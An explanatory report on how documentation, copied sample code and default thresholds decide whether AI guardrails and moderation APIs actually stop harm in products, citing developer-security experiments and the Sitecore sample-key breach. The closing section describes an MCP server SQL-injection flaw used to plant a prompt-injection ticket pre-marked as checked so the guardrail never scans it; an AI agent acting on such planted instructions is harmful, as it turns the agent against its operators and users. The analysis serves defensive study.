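# How Integration Documentation Affects Whether AI Safety Tools Work in Practice

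## What integration documentation is, and how a safety tool loses effect on the way to a product

Integration documentation is everything a developer reads to connect a software component to a product, including the README, quickstart, sample code, reference pages and notes on moving to a new version. In AI products, some of these components are safety tools, which are separate software or services that check or limit what an AI system receives, says or does. For example, a company with a chatbot can rent or download a detector for threats or for attempts to trick the model, which its developers connect by following the supplier's instructions. The protection users get depends on how the detector is connected, and it can be much weaker than the protection the supplier measured.

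### A moderation check copied from a quickstart

Suppose a developer runs a homework-help chatbot on one of OpenAI's models and wants to screen it for harmful content. The chatbot reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which defines the requests one program can send to another and the replies it can get back. The developer sends these requests with an SDK (software development kit), a library that wraps them in ready-made functions. OpenAI also offers a free moderation API, which takes text or images and returns labels or scores for kinds of harmful content. The moderation guide includes 27 lines of Python that request these scores together with the model's answer.

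The developer copies the 27 lines and runs them. The program sends a message and receives an answer with two moderation results, one for the message and one for the answer. It stops with an error if either check failed. Otherwise it prints each result's `flagged` field, which is true or false. Two values appear, so moderation seems to work. The developer adds a line that sends the answer to the student and releases the chatbot.

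This program doesn't block any output. OpenAI explains above the sample that the model "still generates normally" whatever the scores, and tells developers to review the results before showing the output to a user. Further down, it describes the scores as signals for the application's own policy and warns against treating them as an automatic block. A developer who reads only the code misses this guidance and doesn't add a condition to withhold flagged answers, so the application logs the flag and still sends the harmful answer to the student.

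The scene is invented, but researchers have watched developers work this way. Meng, Steinhardt and Schubert gave 11 developers tasks with an unfamiliar API for shipping parcels. The developers built their solutions from the sample code. They had pages of examples open for about 21% of the session and the page explaining concepts for about 8%, and five of the 11 gave that page less than 6% of their reading time. The researchers concluded that developers who like to start coding right away are likely to skip the text and go to the example. The study shows that this habit exists, but with only 11 people and one API, it cannot show how common it is.

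### The pages a developer reads

A README is the introductory file of a software project. GitHub's *About READMEs* describes it as often the first thing a visitor sees, and lists its usual contents: what the project does, why it is useful, how to get started and where to find help. Larger suppliers spread the same material over many pages. *Understanding Documentation Use Through Log Analysis* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2023) sorts the documentation of four Google services by type. A quickstart is a short introduction to using the product, a tutorial walks through a common scenario, and a how-to page covers one specific task. Concept pages explain ideas, reference pages give the details of each request and setting, and release notes list what changed in a new version.

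Each of the four services had around 150 pages of guides and around 300 pages of reference material and release notes. Only developers who open one of those 300 pages will see a warning on it. Nam and colleagues also found, from the page views of more than 100,000 users, that newcomers and experienced users of a service tended to read different parts of its documentation.

AI assistants have not replaced these pages. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey of almost 900 developers. In the survey, 64% used AI to learn, but only 1% used AI alone, and 58% combined it with technical documentation. Experienced developers were about as likely to turn first to documentation (30%) as to AI (29%).

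### Scores, thresholds and errors

A guardrail is a safety component that inspects a language model's inputs, outputs or tool calls (its requests to run another program, such as a search or a refund) and can block them. Many guardrails work by comparing a risk score with a threshold. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a function that computes a risk score S(y) for a text y, lets the text through if S(y) is at or below a threshold τ, and returns nothing if S(y) is higher. The paper gives OpenAI's moderation API as an example but, as the homework chatbot shows, that API supplies only the score and the flag. The integrator, the developer or organisation that builds the component into a product, has to write the code that blocks the text.

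The threshold is the score above which a tool treats content as harmful. In the spam filter example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5 the filter treats both as spam, and at 0.95 only the first. If the integrator sets no threshold, the default applies. *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a wrapper around OpenAI's service that rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the developer changes it. Google cautions that 0.5 can seem intuitive but be a bad choice when one kind of error is worse than the other or when the content being detected is rare. Both conditions are common in moderation.

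A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the detector flags:

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags. Integrators care about both this rate and recall. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 90 harmful messages and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. An integrator whose users are annoyed by false alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold, which reduces them but generally reduces recall as well.

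### What the integrator decides

A benchmark score measures a detector's performance at one threshold on one set of examples. It doesn't cover where the detector runs in the product, how the integrator configures it, or what the product does with the result.

Where a safety check is placed matters because a chatbot may read web pages, call tools and pass work to other models, as well as handle the user's message. In *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for products built from several cooperating agents, OpenAI warns that guardrails attached to an agent "don't run everywhere" and recommends putting validation next to any tool that can cause a side effect.

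Configuration covers thresholds, categories and lists of blocked terms. Microsoft invites developers to try its content safety service on a web page, set the severity levels they will allow, and copy the resulting code into their product. Those settings determine whether the service returns "Accepted" or "Rejected", so two products with the same detector can return opposite results for the same sentence. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) classifies rule sets and filter lists as safety-critical for this reason, and notes that a deployed system can behave very differently from its underlying model tested alone.

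The product then has to act on the verdict. In OpenAI's agent SDK, a violation triggers a "tripwire", a signal that stops the run. The sample code catches this signal and prints a message saying that the guardrail blocked the request. In the homework chatbot, by contrast, a violation only changes one word in a log.

### Multiplying the losses

A simple piece of accounting brings these decisions together:

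harm stopped = coverage × share of checks finished in time × recall at the chosen threshold × share of verdicts acted on

Coverage is the share of the product's relevant traffic that reaches the safety component. "In time" means before the user sees the text or the tool runs. Each factor is a share of what passed the previous step, so recall in the formula covers only the harmful items whose checks finished in time. The table uses invented shares to show what happens to 1,000 harmful messages in a product.

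| Step | Share that passes (invented) | Harmful messages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The message reaches the guardrail | 0.70 | 700 |
| The check finishes in time | 0.95 | 665 |
| The detector flags the message | 0.90 | about 599 |
| The product acts on the flag | 0.98 | about 587 |

The product 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 is about 0.59, so a detector with 90% recall stops 59% of the harm in this installation. Of the roughly 413 messages that get through, 300 never reached the detector, and it misjudged about 67. A flawless detector in the same installation would stop 65%. Keeping the 90% detector and raising coverage from 0.70 to 0.95 would stop 80%.

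Public health researchers have used this kind of calculation for decades. Karim and de Savigny (2023), in *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, trace it to a 1985 paper by Peter Tugwell and colleagues, who modelled a treatment's success in a population as a chain of conditional probabilities: coverage, accurate diagnosis, the provider's compliance with guidelines, the patient's adherence, and the treatment's efficacy. Overall performance is the product of these steps, so modest losses at each one compound into a large loss. Typical published results show less than 20% of the people in need benefiting from interventions that work more than 80% of the time under trial conditions. A treatment with 80% efficacy falls that far if the other four steps average about 71% each. Malaria researchers call this pattern "effectiveness decay", and *malERA*, a research agenda for eliminating the disease,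 includes a staircase diagram of it, also with hypothetical percentages.

The comparison supports the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how large the losses are in AI products, and it leaves out adversaries. An attacker who finds an unchecked route into a chatbot will keep using it, so a guardrail that covers 70% of ordinary traffic may cover far less than 70% of attacks. The formula also counts every harmful item equally, whether it is an insult or instructions for a weapon.

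The example's invented recall of 90% may be too high. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three downloadable guardrails on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attacks on models and harmless text. On average, Granite Guardian missed 59% of the items it should have flagged, GPT-OSS-Safeguard missed 49% and Qwen3Guard missed 46%, with false positive rates between 6% and 10%. Several of the datasets contain prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), which is harder to detect than openly harmful requests, so the guardrails might do better in a product with simpler traffic. If the example product had Qwen3Guard's 54% recall instead of 90%, it would stop about 35% of the harm.

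Documentation affects all four factors. If a developer copies sample code that checks only the user's message, text from a web page goes unexamined until somebody adds another call. Timing depends on whether the sample runs the check before the model or alongside it. The share of verdicts acted on depends on whether the sample blocks flagged content or only prints the verdict.

Google points out that metrics such as recall change with the detector's threshold. An integrator who keeps a default of 0.5, or copies 0.8 from somebody's example, therefore sets the recall without knowing what it is. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that custom rules based on the scores may need recalibration, so recall can also change while the integrator's code stays the same.

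### Why the losses are easy to miss

A badly connected guardrail usually produces no error. The homework chatbot runs, the moderation service responds to every request it receives, and the log records its verdicts. If a message never reaches the guardrail, the log contains no verdict for it.

Published evaluations do not show the problem because their design removes it. Kuamr and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI and included its products in their comparison, generated an output for each test item, passed it to every guardrail, waited for the decision, and recorded it along with the delay. This procedure guarantees coverage, timeliness and action on the verdict, so only the detector's judgement varies. The delays ranged from about 0.04 seconds to almost 9 seconds. The benchmark counts the slowest verdict the same as an instant one, but in a live chat the user may have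 read the answer before that verdict arrives.

Operators have trouble checking recall because privacy rules and contracts often forbid staff to read what users type. As Faulkner and colleagues describe, the operator can see what the guardrail decided but not whether it decided correctly. The other factors are easier to measure because an integrator can compare the number of messages with the number of checks, and the time of each verdict with the time of each reply, without reading the conversations.

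Some operators do measure the installed system. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that a guardrail running in production across various agents had fewer than 1% false blocks and fewer than 2% false allows, for direct attacks by users and for requests outside an agent's domain. The paper describes the guardrail's upkeep as a continuing process that needs monitoring, standard evaluations, collected feedback and peer review of every change to its configuration.

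## Experiments on how documentation changes the security of code

Developers misused protective components long before AI guardrails existed, and security researchers have run controlled experiments on how documentation contributes to this. In a typical experiment, researchers vary the documentation available to developers, who write a short piece of code to protect something, such as a stored password. The researchers then judge separately whether the code works and whether it is secure. Most of the tasks involve cryptography, where the two judgements often differ because a program can encrypt and decrypt a message without errors while using a method that an attacker can break.

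### Working code and secure code

*How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. The researchers gave 54 people with Android experience, most of them students, an unfinished location-tracking app and four programming tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could consult only Android's official documentation, another only Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and another only two books. The remaining participants could use the books and anything on the web. The instructions did not mention security. The researchers had checked in advance that each resource contained a secure solution to every task.

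Each task also had an insecure solution that worked. In one, participants had to move the app to an encrypted connection, but the server's certificate (a digital proof of identity) listed the wrong address and caused an error. Making the app accept every certificate removes the error, but it also lets an attacker pose as the server. In another task, participants had to store a user's login details on the phone, and their code would work even if it let every other app read those details.

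The groups had 13 or 14 members each, and they produced these solutions:

| Permitted resource | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |

The documentation group and the Stack Overflow group each produced 18 secure, working solutions. The Stack Overflow group produced 14 more working solutions overall, but the entire difference was insecure code. Secure solutions made up 86% of working solutions in the documentation group and 51% in the Stack Overflow group, but the 86% overstates how well the official documentation worked, because its readers failed to complete 60% of the tasks.

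Developers notice when code doesn't run, so those failures would not have reached an app's users. At work, though, they would have looked for help elsewhere. Everyone in the free-choice group opened the official documentation, but as time ran out they often pasted code from Stack Overflow instead. A third of the group's working solutions were insecure.

Readers of the official documentation could explain the secure approach, and some wrote an outline of it, but they often didn't know how to turn it into working code. Stack Overflow offered code that participants could paste. Of the 41 relevant threads they visited, 20 contained ready-to-use code. In 10 of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of the 10 included an explanation of the risk.

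Warnings did not always help. One participant remarked "but for a real app, you should not do this!" and then used the code anyway. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and they mentioned security in only about a fifth of the tasks.

The book group matched the Stack Overflow group on working code and produced 1.5 times as many secure solutions, so speed and security do not necessarily conflict. Acar and colleagues recommended adding more secure, copyable examples to official documentation, but their experiment compared whole resources that differ in many ways, so it could not show whether examples alone would be enough.

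### Simpler libraries and better examples

A supplier could also make the component itself harder to misuse. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) tested five Python encryption libraries on 256 developers recruited through GitHub. Three, Keyczar, PyNaCl and cryptography.io, are advertised as easy to use and make many technical choices for the developer. The other two, PyCrypto and M2Crypto, leave more of those choices open. Each participant used one library for a short set of tasks, such as creating a key, storing it safely and encrypting a text with it. This time the instructions stressed security, and the code was for people gathering evidence in dangerous places, where an opponent might seize their devices.

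The simpler libraries led to more secure code. On the easier set of tasks, the odds that a working solution was secure (secure solutions divided by insecure ones) were about 25 times higher with Keyczar, 19 times higher with cryptography.io and 11 times higher with PyNaCl than with PyCrypto.

Keyczar's result needs a large caveat because few people could get the library to work. Participants produced 23 working solutions in 91 attempts, and 18 of the 23 were secure. The documentation was an 11-page technical report with a few abbreviated examples, and one participant commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." People who succeed despite such documentation may also be better at security, which would exaggerate the library's advantage. A developer who gives up on Keyczar may turn to PyCrypto, which participants found easier to use but which had the worst security results.

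PyCrypto had relatively strong documentation, and working code for it was easy to find online. Acar and colleagues concluded that good documentation and examples seem to compensate for a complicated library when the goal is working code, but not when the goal is security. Insecure examples may explain why. Eleven PyCrypto participants chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code. PyCrypto's own documentation used a plain string of text as an encryption key in its example, and PyCrypto users were the most likely to skip the step that turns a password into a strong key.

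Developers can make a secure example insecure when they adapt it, as some did with cryptography.io. A program that turns a password into a key should mix in a random value, called a salt, so that an attacker cannot prepare a list of likely keys in advance. The example in the documentation used a random salt but did not explain why it had to be random. Ten solutions used a fixed value instead, more than with any other library. The developers had adapted the example to their own program without realizing that they had removed its protection against lists of keys prepared in advance.

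In 78 of 396 cases (20%), participants rated their solution as secure when the researchers had found it insecure.

Each library in this experiment came with its own documentation, so the effects of the library and its documentation are hard to separate. Kai Mindermann and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart isolated the effect of documentation by leaving the libraries unchanged and adding examples. They built CryptoExamples, a website of short, complete and tested programs for common encryption tasks. For *Usability and Security Effects of Code Examples on Crypto APIs* (2018), they asked 58 students to add encryption to a Java program that sent its messages unprotected. Half used Java's standard library and half used Keyczar. All the students searched the web for examples, but some in each half started with the matching CryptoExamples page open in their browser.

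Students who had the page were 73% more likely to finish the task, and 184% more likely if they used the standard library. The average pace rose from 0.58 to 1.3 tasks per hour. An automated scanner found 66% fewer possible vulnerabilities in their code. The scanner reports suspicious patterns, so this figure is less certain than a count by expert reviewers.

The paper also repeats the misleading figure that only 17% of code examples on Stack Overflow are secure. In the Android study, 17% is the share of all 41 threads that contained only secure code, and more than half of the 41 had no ready-to-use code.

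A follow-up study, *Fluid Intelligence Doesn't Matter!* (Mindermann and Wagner, 2020), tested each of two libraries with two kinds of help. In the study, 76 first- and second-year students had 80 minutes to encrypt a text, decrypt it and check that nobody had tampered with it. They used either Java's standard library or Tink, a Google library with a simpler interface. Within each group, some students received the CryptoExamples page and others relied on what they could find. The table shows the mean share of the task that students completed.

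| Library | Without CryptoExamples | With CryptoExamples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java standard library | 0.376 | 0.836 | +0.460 |
| Tink | 0.368 | 0.841 | +0.473 |

In the table, the choice of library changed the result by less than 0.01, while the examples more than doubled it. In this test, a supplier who added good examples without simplifying the interface would have gained almost all of the improvement in completed work. Once students had the examples, the simpler interface did help them work faster, at 1.29 tasks per hour with Tink against 0.99 with the standard library.

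The result is more informative about completion than about security. With the standard library, the mean number of security bugs fell from 3.28 to 0.33 when students had the examples. The two-page paper gives no such figures for Tink, so it does not show whether Tink alone would have produced safer code. The Python experiment suggests that simpler libraries make working code safer. The two results are compatible if examples mainly determine whether a developer finishes, and if both examples and library design affect whether the finished code is secure.

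After the experiment, Mindermann and Wagner reassigned participants according to whether their activity logs showed them using CryptoExamples. This undermines the comparison, because students who find a good source unaided may be stronger programmers. The problem is less worrying because students' scores on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, had almost no bearing on the results.

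The students without CryptoExamples also had examples, since they could search the whole web, but they lacked one whose steps closely matched those of their own task. Mindermann and Wagner call this match procedural similarity, and they found no other example in the students' browsing that came close to it. They concluded that abstract, generic samples help little.

### Getting the example in front of the developer

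A code example can only help developers who see it. In *Zur Benutzbarkeit und Verwendung von API-Dokumentationen* ("On the usability and use of API documentation"), Huesmann, Zeier and colleagues (2020) used eye tracking to record what 22 programmers, six of them from industry, looked at while building parts of a chat program with two encryption libraries. With the researchers' own documentation site, participants looked at code for an average of 494 seconds and at explanatory text for about 16 seconds. Many never left the home page, and one found the tutorial only at the very end.

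With Tink's documentation, however, participants spent 302 seconds looking at code and 210 looking at text, so developers don't always ignore text. They may turn to it when the code isn't enough. The Tink task took them 43 minutes on average, compared with 30 for the other task. But this explanation is a guess, because the libraries differed as well as the sites, and the eye tracker produced usable recordings from only 12 or 13 people for each.

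The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, warns documentation writers about the same habit and adds that a web search may take a developer to any page of the documentation, not just the first.

In *I just looked for the solution!*, Gorski, Möller and colleagues (2021) tested where security information should go. They added instructions for a Content Security Policy to the official documentation for putting Google Maps, a product unrelated to security, on a website. Such a policy sets which sources the browser may load scripts from. According to *12 Angry Developers* (2021), a correctly written policy limits the damage when an attacker plants a script in a page, but attackers can easily bypass the vast majority of policies in use.

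The researchers wrote three versions of the documentation that integrated the security information differently, and observed 49 participants with an eye tracker. Participants mostly skimmed the pages for code that would solve their task. The position of the security examples significantly affected how long people took to find them, and closeness to the code for the map itself was decisive. The examples also significantly helped participants write secure policies, but developers wanted further information that the added material did not provide.

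Many developers reach documentation through a search engine, where the supplier has less control over what they see first. For *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) collected searches about encryption from 192 developers. They estimated a 23% chance that one of the top three Google results led to insecure code on Stack Overflow, against 9% for secure code. Developers made 79% of their clicks on the top three results.

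The researchers then built a version of Google Search that ranked secure Stack Overflow pages higher and insecure ones lower. They asked 218 developers to solve three Java encryption tasks, some using this version and others using the original, without telling them about the difference. Among the Stack Overflow results that the researchers could classify, 69% were insecure in the original search and 17% in the modified one.

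The modified search had a much smaller effect on the code than on the search results. Among people who searched less than the median, both groups submitted an average of about 1.6 secure solutions out of three. Among those who searched more, the average was about 1.9 with the modified search and 1.6 with the original. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional search per task raised the odds of a secure solution by about 13% in the group with the modified search. Being assigned to that group had no significant effect by itself.

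Fischer and colleagues attribute this to how much participants searched, since a better ranking can only help people who search. That is plausible, but participants chose how much to search, and those who searched a lot may have differed in other ways. The group with the modified search also included 19 people who produced only one working solution, compared with 9 in the other group. The study supports a modest benefit for developers who rely heavily on search, but it is weak evidence that re-ranking would help developers in general.

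### Students, short tasks and close matches

Most participants in several of these experiments were students. The available comparisons suggest that professionals get code to work more often, but that their working code is no more secure. In the Android experiment, the 14 participants who were working as programmers, or had recently done so, completed an average of 2.8 of the four tasks, compared with 2.1 for the others. Of their working solutions, 69% were secure, compared with 66% for the others.

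Two larger studies had similar results. In the Python study, three quarters of the participants programmed as their main job, and neither their experience with Python nor their familiarity with the library predicted how secure their code was. In the study of the modified search engine, about three quarters of the developers called themselves professionals, and their code did not differ significantly in security from that of the other developers.

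This reply works less well for the two Stuttgart experiments, which found the largest effects of examples and included no group of professionals. An encryption specialist who already knows the steps has less to gain from seeing them. Mindermann and Wagner extend their result only to beginners and to professionals who are new to cryptography. Most developers connecting a safety component for the first time are like the second group, because they are new to the field even if they are not new to programming.

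The short tasks are a harder problem. Participants had between 20 minutes and an hour or two, worked alone, and stopped when the code ran. Acar and colleagues defend their time limit as a simulation of tight deadlines, which is fair for a first draft, but a company may then review, test and correct the code over months. The experiments therefore measure how documentation affects the code a developer first writes, but not how much of that code survives until release.

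Self-selection affects the online studies. In the Python experiment, 1,571 people agreed to take part and 256 provided usable results. Participants were about half as likely to finish with Keyczar or M2Crypto as with PyCrypto, so the people who remained in those groups were probably more persistent or capable. That difference would bias the comparison between libraries even though participants were randomly assigned.

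The close match between example and task also limits what the Stuttgart results can show. The experimenters knew the task in advance and could provide a page that fitted it, whereas a supplier has to guess what thousands of customers will build. Mindermann and Wagner respond that common needs are predictable, and they took their scenarios from an earlier study of what real projects do with encryption. Students also couldn't simply paste the code, because every example in the 2020 experiment needed substantial changes to solve the task. Even so, the gain of 0.46 is best read as what a well-matched example can achieve, and an average page of documentation will achieve less.

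The experiments cover somewhat more than encryption. Two of the four Android tasks were about permissions, and the Google Maps study was about scripts on websites. In all of these areas, though, experts largely agree on which solutions are secure.

### From encryption to guardrails

All of these experiments tested security features of ordinary software, and none involved a guardrail or a moderation API. Applying their results to AI safety tools is an inference, and it is stronger for some parts of an integration than for others.

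The Google Maps study is the closest parallel to adding AI safety tools. Its participants wanted a working map, and the map would appear without the security policy. Similarly, a developer who adds a chatbot to a product can get it to answer questions without a guardrail. If developers look for security code mainly beside the code for the feature they want, they will probably do the same with moderation code. A supplier should therefore expect fewer developers to find a moderation check on a separate safety page than in the main quickstart.

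An app that accepts every certificate also gives no sign that it is failing, like the homework chatbot. Developers wrongly believed that 20% of their Python solutions were secure, which shows how often they can miss such a failure even when the instructions stress the danger.

The comparison is weaker where the right answer depends on the product. The researchers could score encryption code against fixed rules. For instance, an RSA key needed at least 2,048 bits, and DES always counted as insecure. But no moderation threshold is right for every product, because the same score may justify blocking a message in a children's homework app and allowing it in a forum for crime writers. A developer can therefore copy the correct structure from an example, but not the correct threshold, because whoever wrote the example doesn't know the product. In that structure, the program checks a text before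 showing it and withholds it if the check fails.

In the formula for harm stopped, good examples should raise coverage, the share of checks finished in time and the share of verdicts acted on more reliably than recall, which depends on the threshold. The fixed salts in the Python experiment suggest a partial remedy, which is to explain next to the sample threshold why it matters and when to change it. The experiment included no such explanation, so it did not test whether one would have prevented the mistake.

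AI products also vary more than the encryption tasks did. If examples help mainly when their steps match the developer's own, a supplier needs one for each common design. A sample that checks one message and one answer would be of little help to a developer whose chatbot sends its answer word by word or calls tools. Coding agents, which now write much integration code, may also respond to examples differently from the people in these studies.

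Researchers could test the inference directly with the design that Mindermann and Wagner used. They would give each developer an unfinished chatbot and a guardrail that either only returns a score or blocks harmful text by default. Half of the developers with each guardrail would receive a complete example that fits the chatbot, and the other half would receive the supplier's ordinary reference pages. The researchers would then send the same harmful requests to every finished chatbot and count the harmful answers that reach the user. Unlike a code inspection, this count would reflect the combined effect of coverage, timing, recall and whether the chatbot acts on the guardrail's verdict.

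## How sample code and default settings reach production

The experiments on security documentation ended when the participants' code ran. A company deploys such code to production servers, where it can stay for years, even after the supplier has corrected the documentation page it came from.

Documentation puts values into products in two ways. A developer can copy an example value, which stays in the product's files until somebody replaces it, or leave a setting alone, in which case the software applies its default. The supplier can change a default for every customer who installs a new version, or for everyone at once if the software runs on the supplier's servers, but it cannot replace an example that customers have copied into their own files. Most of the field evidence concerns copied examples in ordinary software. The evidence on defaults comes mainly from Google's guides to the content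 filters of its Gemini models.

### A sample key on live servers

Sitecore sells a content management system, which companies use to run large websites. Its deployment guides from 2017 and earlier included a sample machine key, a pair of secret values that protect data passing between a website and its visitors. Some customers used the sample key on live servers. Joven, Fleischer and colleagues (2025) describe in *ViewState Deserialization Zero-Day Vulnerability in Sitecore Products (CVE-2025-53690)* how an attacker used that key to run code on one of these servers. Their employer, Google's security firm Mandiant, stopped the attack, but only after the intruder had copied configuration files and reached other machines through stolen administrator accounts.

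Sitecore's software runs on ASP.NET, Microsoft's framework for building websites. An ASP.NET page can store its current state, such as the contents of a half-completed form, in a hidden field that the visitor's browser sends back with the next request. Visitors could alter this field, so the server needs a way to recognize its own data. Microsoft's *Code injection attacks using publicly disclosed ASP.NET machine keys* (2025) describes two keys that ASP.NET uses to protect this field. The server uses the validation key to compute a code from the field's contents and attaches the code to the field. When the field comes back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the field if the two codes differ. The server can also encrypt the contents using the decryption key.

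A matching code proves only that whoever wrote the field knew the key. Once the key is in a public guide, anybody can write a field that the server accepts as its own. The server also turns the field's contents back into working parts of a program, so an attacker who can forge the field can make it run code.

ASP.NET generates a machine key by default and stores it on the server, so nobody needs to choose one in the simplest installation. Administrators set a fixed key when several servers share a site's traffic, because a form issued by one server may be submitted to another. In those installations, the copied example replaced a safe default.

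The US cybersecurity agency CISA described the Sitecore flaw as involving "default machine keys", according to The Hacker News' *Critical Sitecore Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation* (2025). This wording obscures the remedy, because Sitecore's improved default, which generates a unique key in updated deployments, does not replace the copied key on older servers. Administrators have to replace that key themselves, so Sitecore also had to notify the affected customers.

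Sites with the sample key worked normally, which helps explain why it lasted about eight years. Sitecore could have printed a placeholder such as "PUT_YOUR_KEY_HERE" instead. ASP.NET accepts only hexadecimal digits in a fixed key, so a site with that placeholder would have stopped with an error until the customer supplied a real key.

Ryan Dewhurst of the security company watchTowr blamed both sides in CyberScoop's *Sitecore zero-day vulnerability springs up from exposed machine key*, saying that users should know not to copy public keys and that Sitecore should adequately warn them. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53690* (2025), the official entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, makes the customers' mistake look more understandable, because it lists as vulnerable those who "followed the deployment instructions" and used the sample key. It rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10.

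Nobody has published a count of the affected servers. The Record's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Sitecore zero-day following hacking reports* reports that "many customers" used the sample key and never changed it. Mandiant reported one attack. In January 2026, The Record reported that security researchers at Cisco Talos had tracked several intrusions through the same flaw by a group they linked to the Chinese government.

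### Other public keys

Public machine keys also came from sources other than Sitecore. In December 2024 Microsoft saw an attacker use another public key to inject malicious code into a server. By February 2025 it had identified over 3,000 such keys in public documentation and code repositories. Attackers had previously tended to use stolen keys, which criminals often sell to each other. Microsoft considers the public keys potentially more dangerous because they appear in several repositories and developers may have copied them into their own code unchanged.

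The 3,000 figure counts keys rather than servers. One key may protect hundreds of websites and another none, so the figure measures how much unsafe sample material was in circulation. Some of that material came from Microsoft's own public documentation. The company has removed sample keys from what it called "limited instances" there, which prevents new copies but does not protect servers that already have one.

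In *Paying the TOLL*, Bitam and Chan describe a worldwide campaign that began with machine keys copied from Stack Overflow or Microsoft's documentation. Working with a partner that scans the internet, they found 571 servers outside China, across all industries, carrying the attackers' software. The count excludes servers that use a publicly available key but have not yet been infected.

### Copies of flawed tutorials

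Copying a secret key from an example is enough to make it unsafe, but more often the sample code itself contains a mistake. Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, looked for such mistakes in tutorials and then in real projects. They searched Google for six phrases that a beginner building a website might use, such as "php search form", and checked the top five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six of the nine were open to SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, which lets the visitor add their own commands.

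The researchers then searched 64,415 projects written in PHP, a common language for websites, for code with the same structure as the flawed samples. Their program ignored differences in variable names, since people who copy code often rename variables. It found 820 matches. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed 117 vulnerabilities.

Only eight of the 117 were replicas of tutorial code, all from a single tutorial on the first page of Google's results and all in little-known projects. The other 109 resemble the tutorials, but their developers could have made the same mistake unaided, because pasting a visitor's text into a command is an obvious way to write a search form. The study shows that flawed samples reach real projects, but it is only weak evidence of how often this happens.

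The most popular projects, those with ten or more GitHub stars, had about 3 of these flaws per 10,000 projects, compared with about 22 for projects with four to nine stars and about 19 for those with fewer. Unruh and colleagues noticed that the better-known projects widely used newer database functions that resist this kind of attack. These functions may have protected the projects even if their developers had read the same tutorials.

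### Copies that miss later corrections

Stack Overflow users keep editing answers after they post them, sometimes to fix a security flaw. *Impact of Knowledge-Sharing Platforms on Software Security and Academic Research* (Jallow, 2025) reports what happens to code copied from those answers. In a study first published in 2024, Jallow and three colleagues compared 1.5 million Stack Overflow code snippets, each at least ten lines long and edited at least once, with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects.

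The researchers found matching code in 2,824 projects and traced it to 4,755 snippet versions. Of these, 2,405 (51%) were older than the current version on Stack Overflow. The outdated code was in 2,109 projects, almost a fifth of all those examined. They also checked the matching files' histories and found no sign that any project had ever adopted a later edit.

The 51% figure excludes snippets that nobody had edited, which cannot be outdated, so the share among all copied snippets is lower. Most edits have nothing to do with security. After checking the candidates by hand, the researchers found 26 posts with fixes for bugs or security flaws that were missing from 43 projects, about 2% of the projects with outdated code. They consider 43 a lower bound, because their method discarded some possible matches and relied on Stack Overflow users to point out flaws.

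One of the 43 was Apache Lucene-Solr, widely used software for building search engines. In January 2012, its developers added the code from a February 2011 version of an answer. Almost ten years after that version appeared, a reader commented that the code could let an attacker read confidential data. Somebody corrected the answer in March 2021, but the researchers found that Lucene-Solr still contained the old version.

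A developer would have had to watch that answer for nine years to learn of the problem. That case was extreme, but long waits were normal. The researchers traced 29 incidents in which a project had copied flawed code and somebody had commented on the flaw. In 17 of them, the comment came after the copying, an average of 1,060 days later.

In the other 12 incidents, developers added the flawed code to their projects when the warning comment had already been on the page for an average of 495 days. The study cannot show whether they missed the comment or read it and used the code anyway, as one participant did in the experiment by Acar and colleagues.

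When the researchers contacted all 43 projects directly, 33 fixed the problem, three replied that they were no longer maintained, and seven did not reply. This suggests that the maintainers had not known about the corrections. Sitecore could notify its customers because it knew who they were, but someone who posts an example online usually doesn't know who has copied it.

The study's design cannot rule out that a project and a Stack Overflow answer both copied their code from somewhere else. The researchers tested their method on 315 pieces of code in files that credited a Stack Overflow answer, and it picked a credited answer in 304 cases. Most copied code carries no credit, so its origin remains an inference.

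### Reference servers for AI agents

AI developers also build on published examples. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, such as a database or an email account. Anthropic created the standard and published reference servers, which are small working programs that show how to make these connections.

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a SQL injection flaw in the reference server for SQLite, a widely used database. Unruh and colleagues had found the same mistake in PHP tutorials. Developers had forked or otherwise copied the project more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it on May 29, 2025.

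The flaw can also defeat a guardrail that works correctly. In Trend Micro's example, a company checks new support tickets for prompt injection before an AI agent acts on them. An attacker uses the flaw to store a ticket that contains hidden instructions and is already marked as having passed the check. The guardrail never scans it, and the agent reads it as an ordinary ticket. In the formula for harm stopped, the flaw lowers coverage but does not change the detector's recall.

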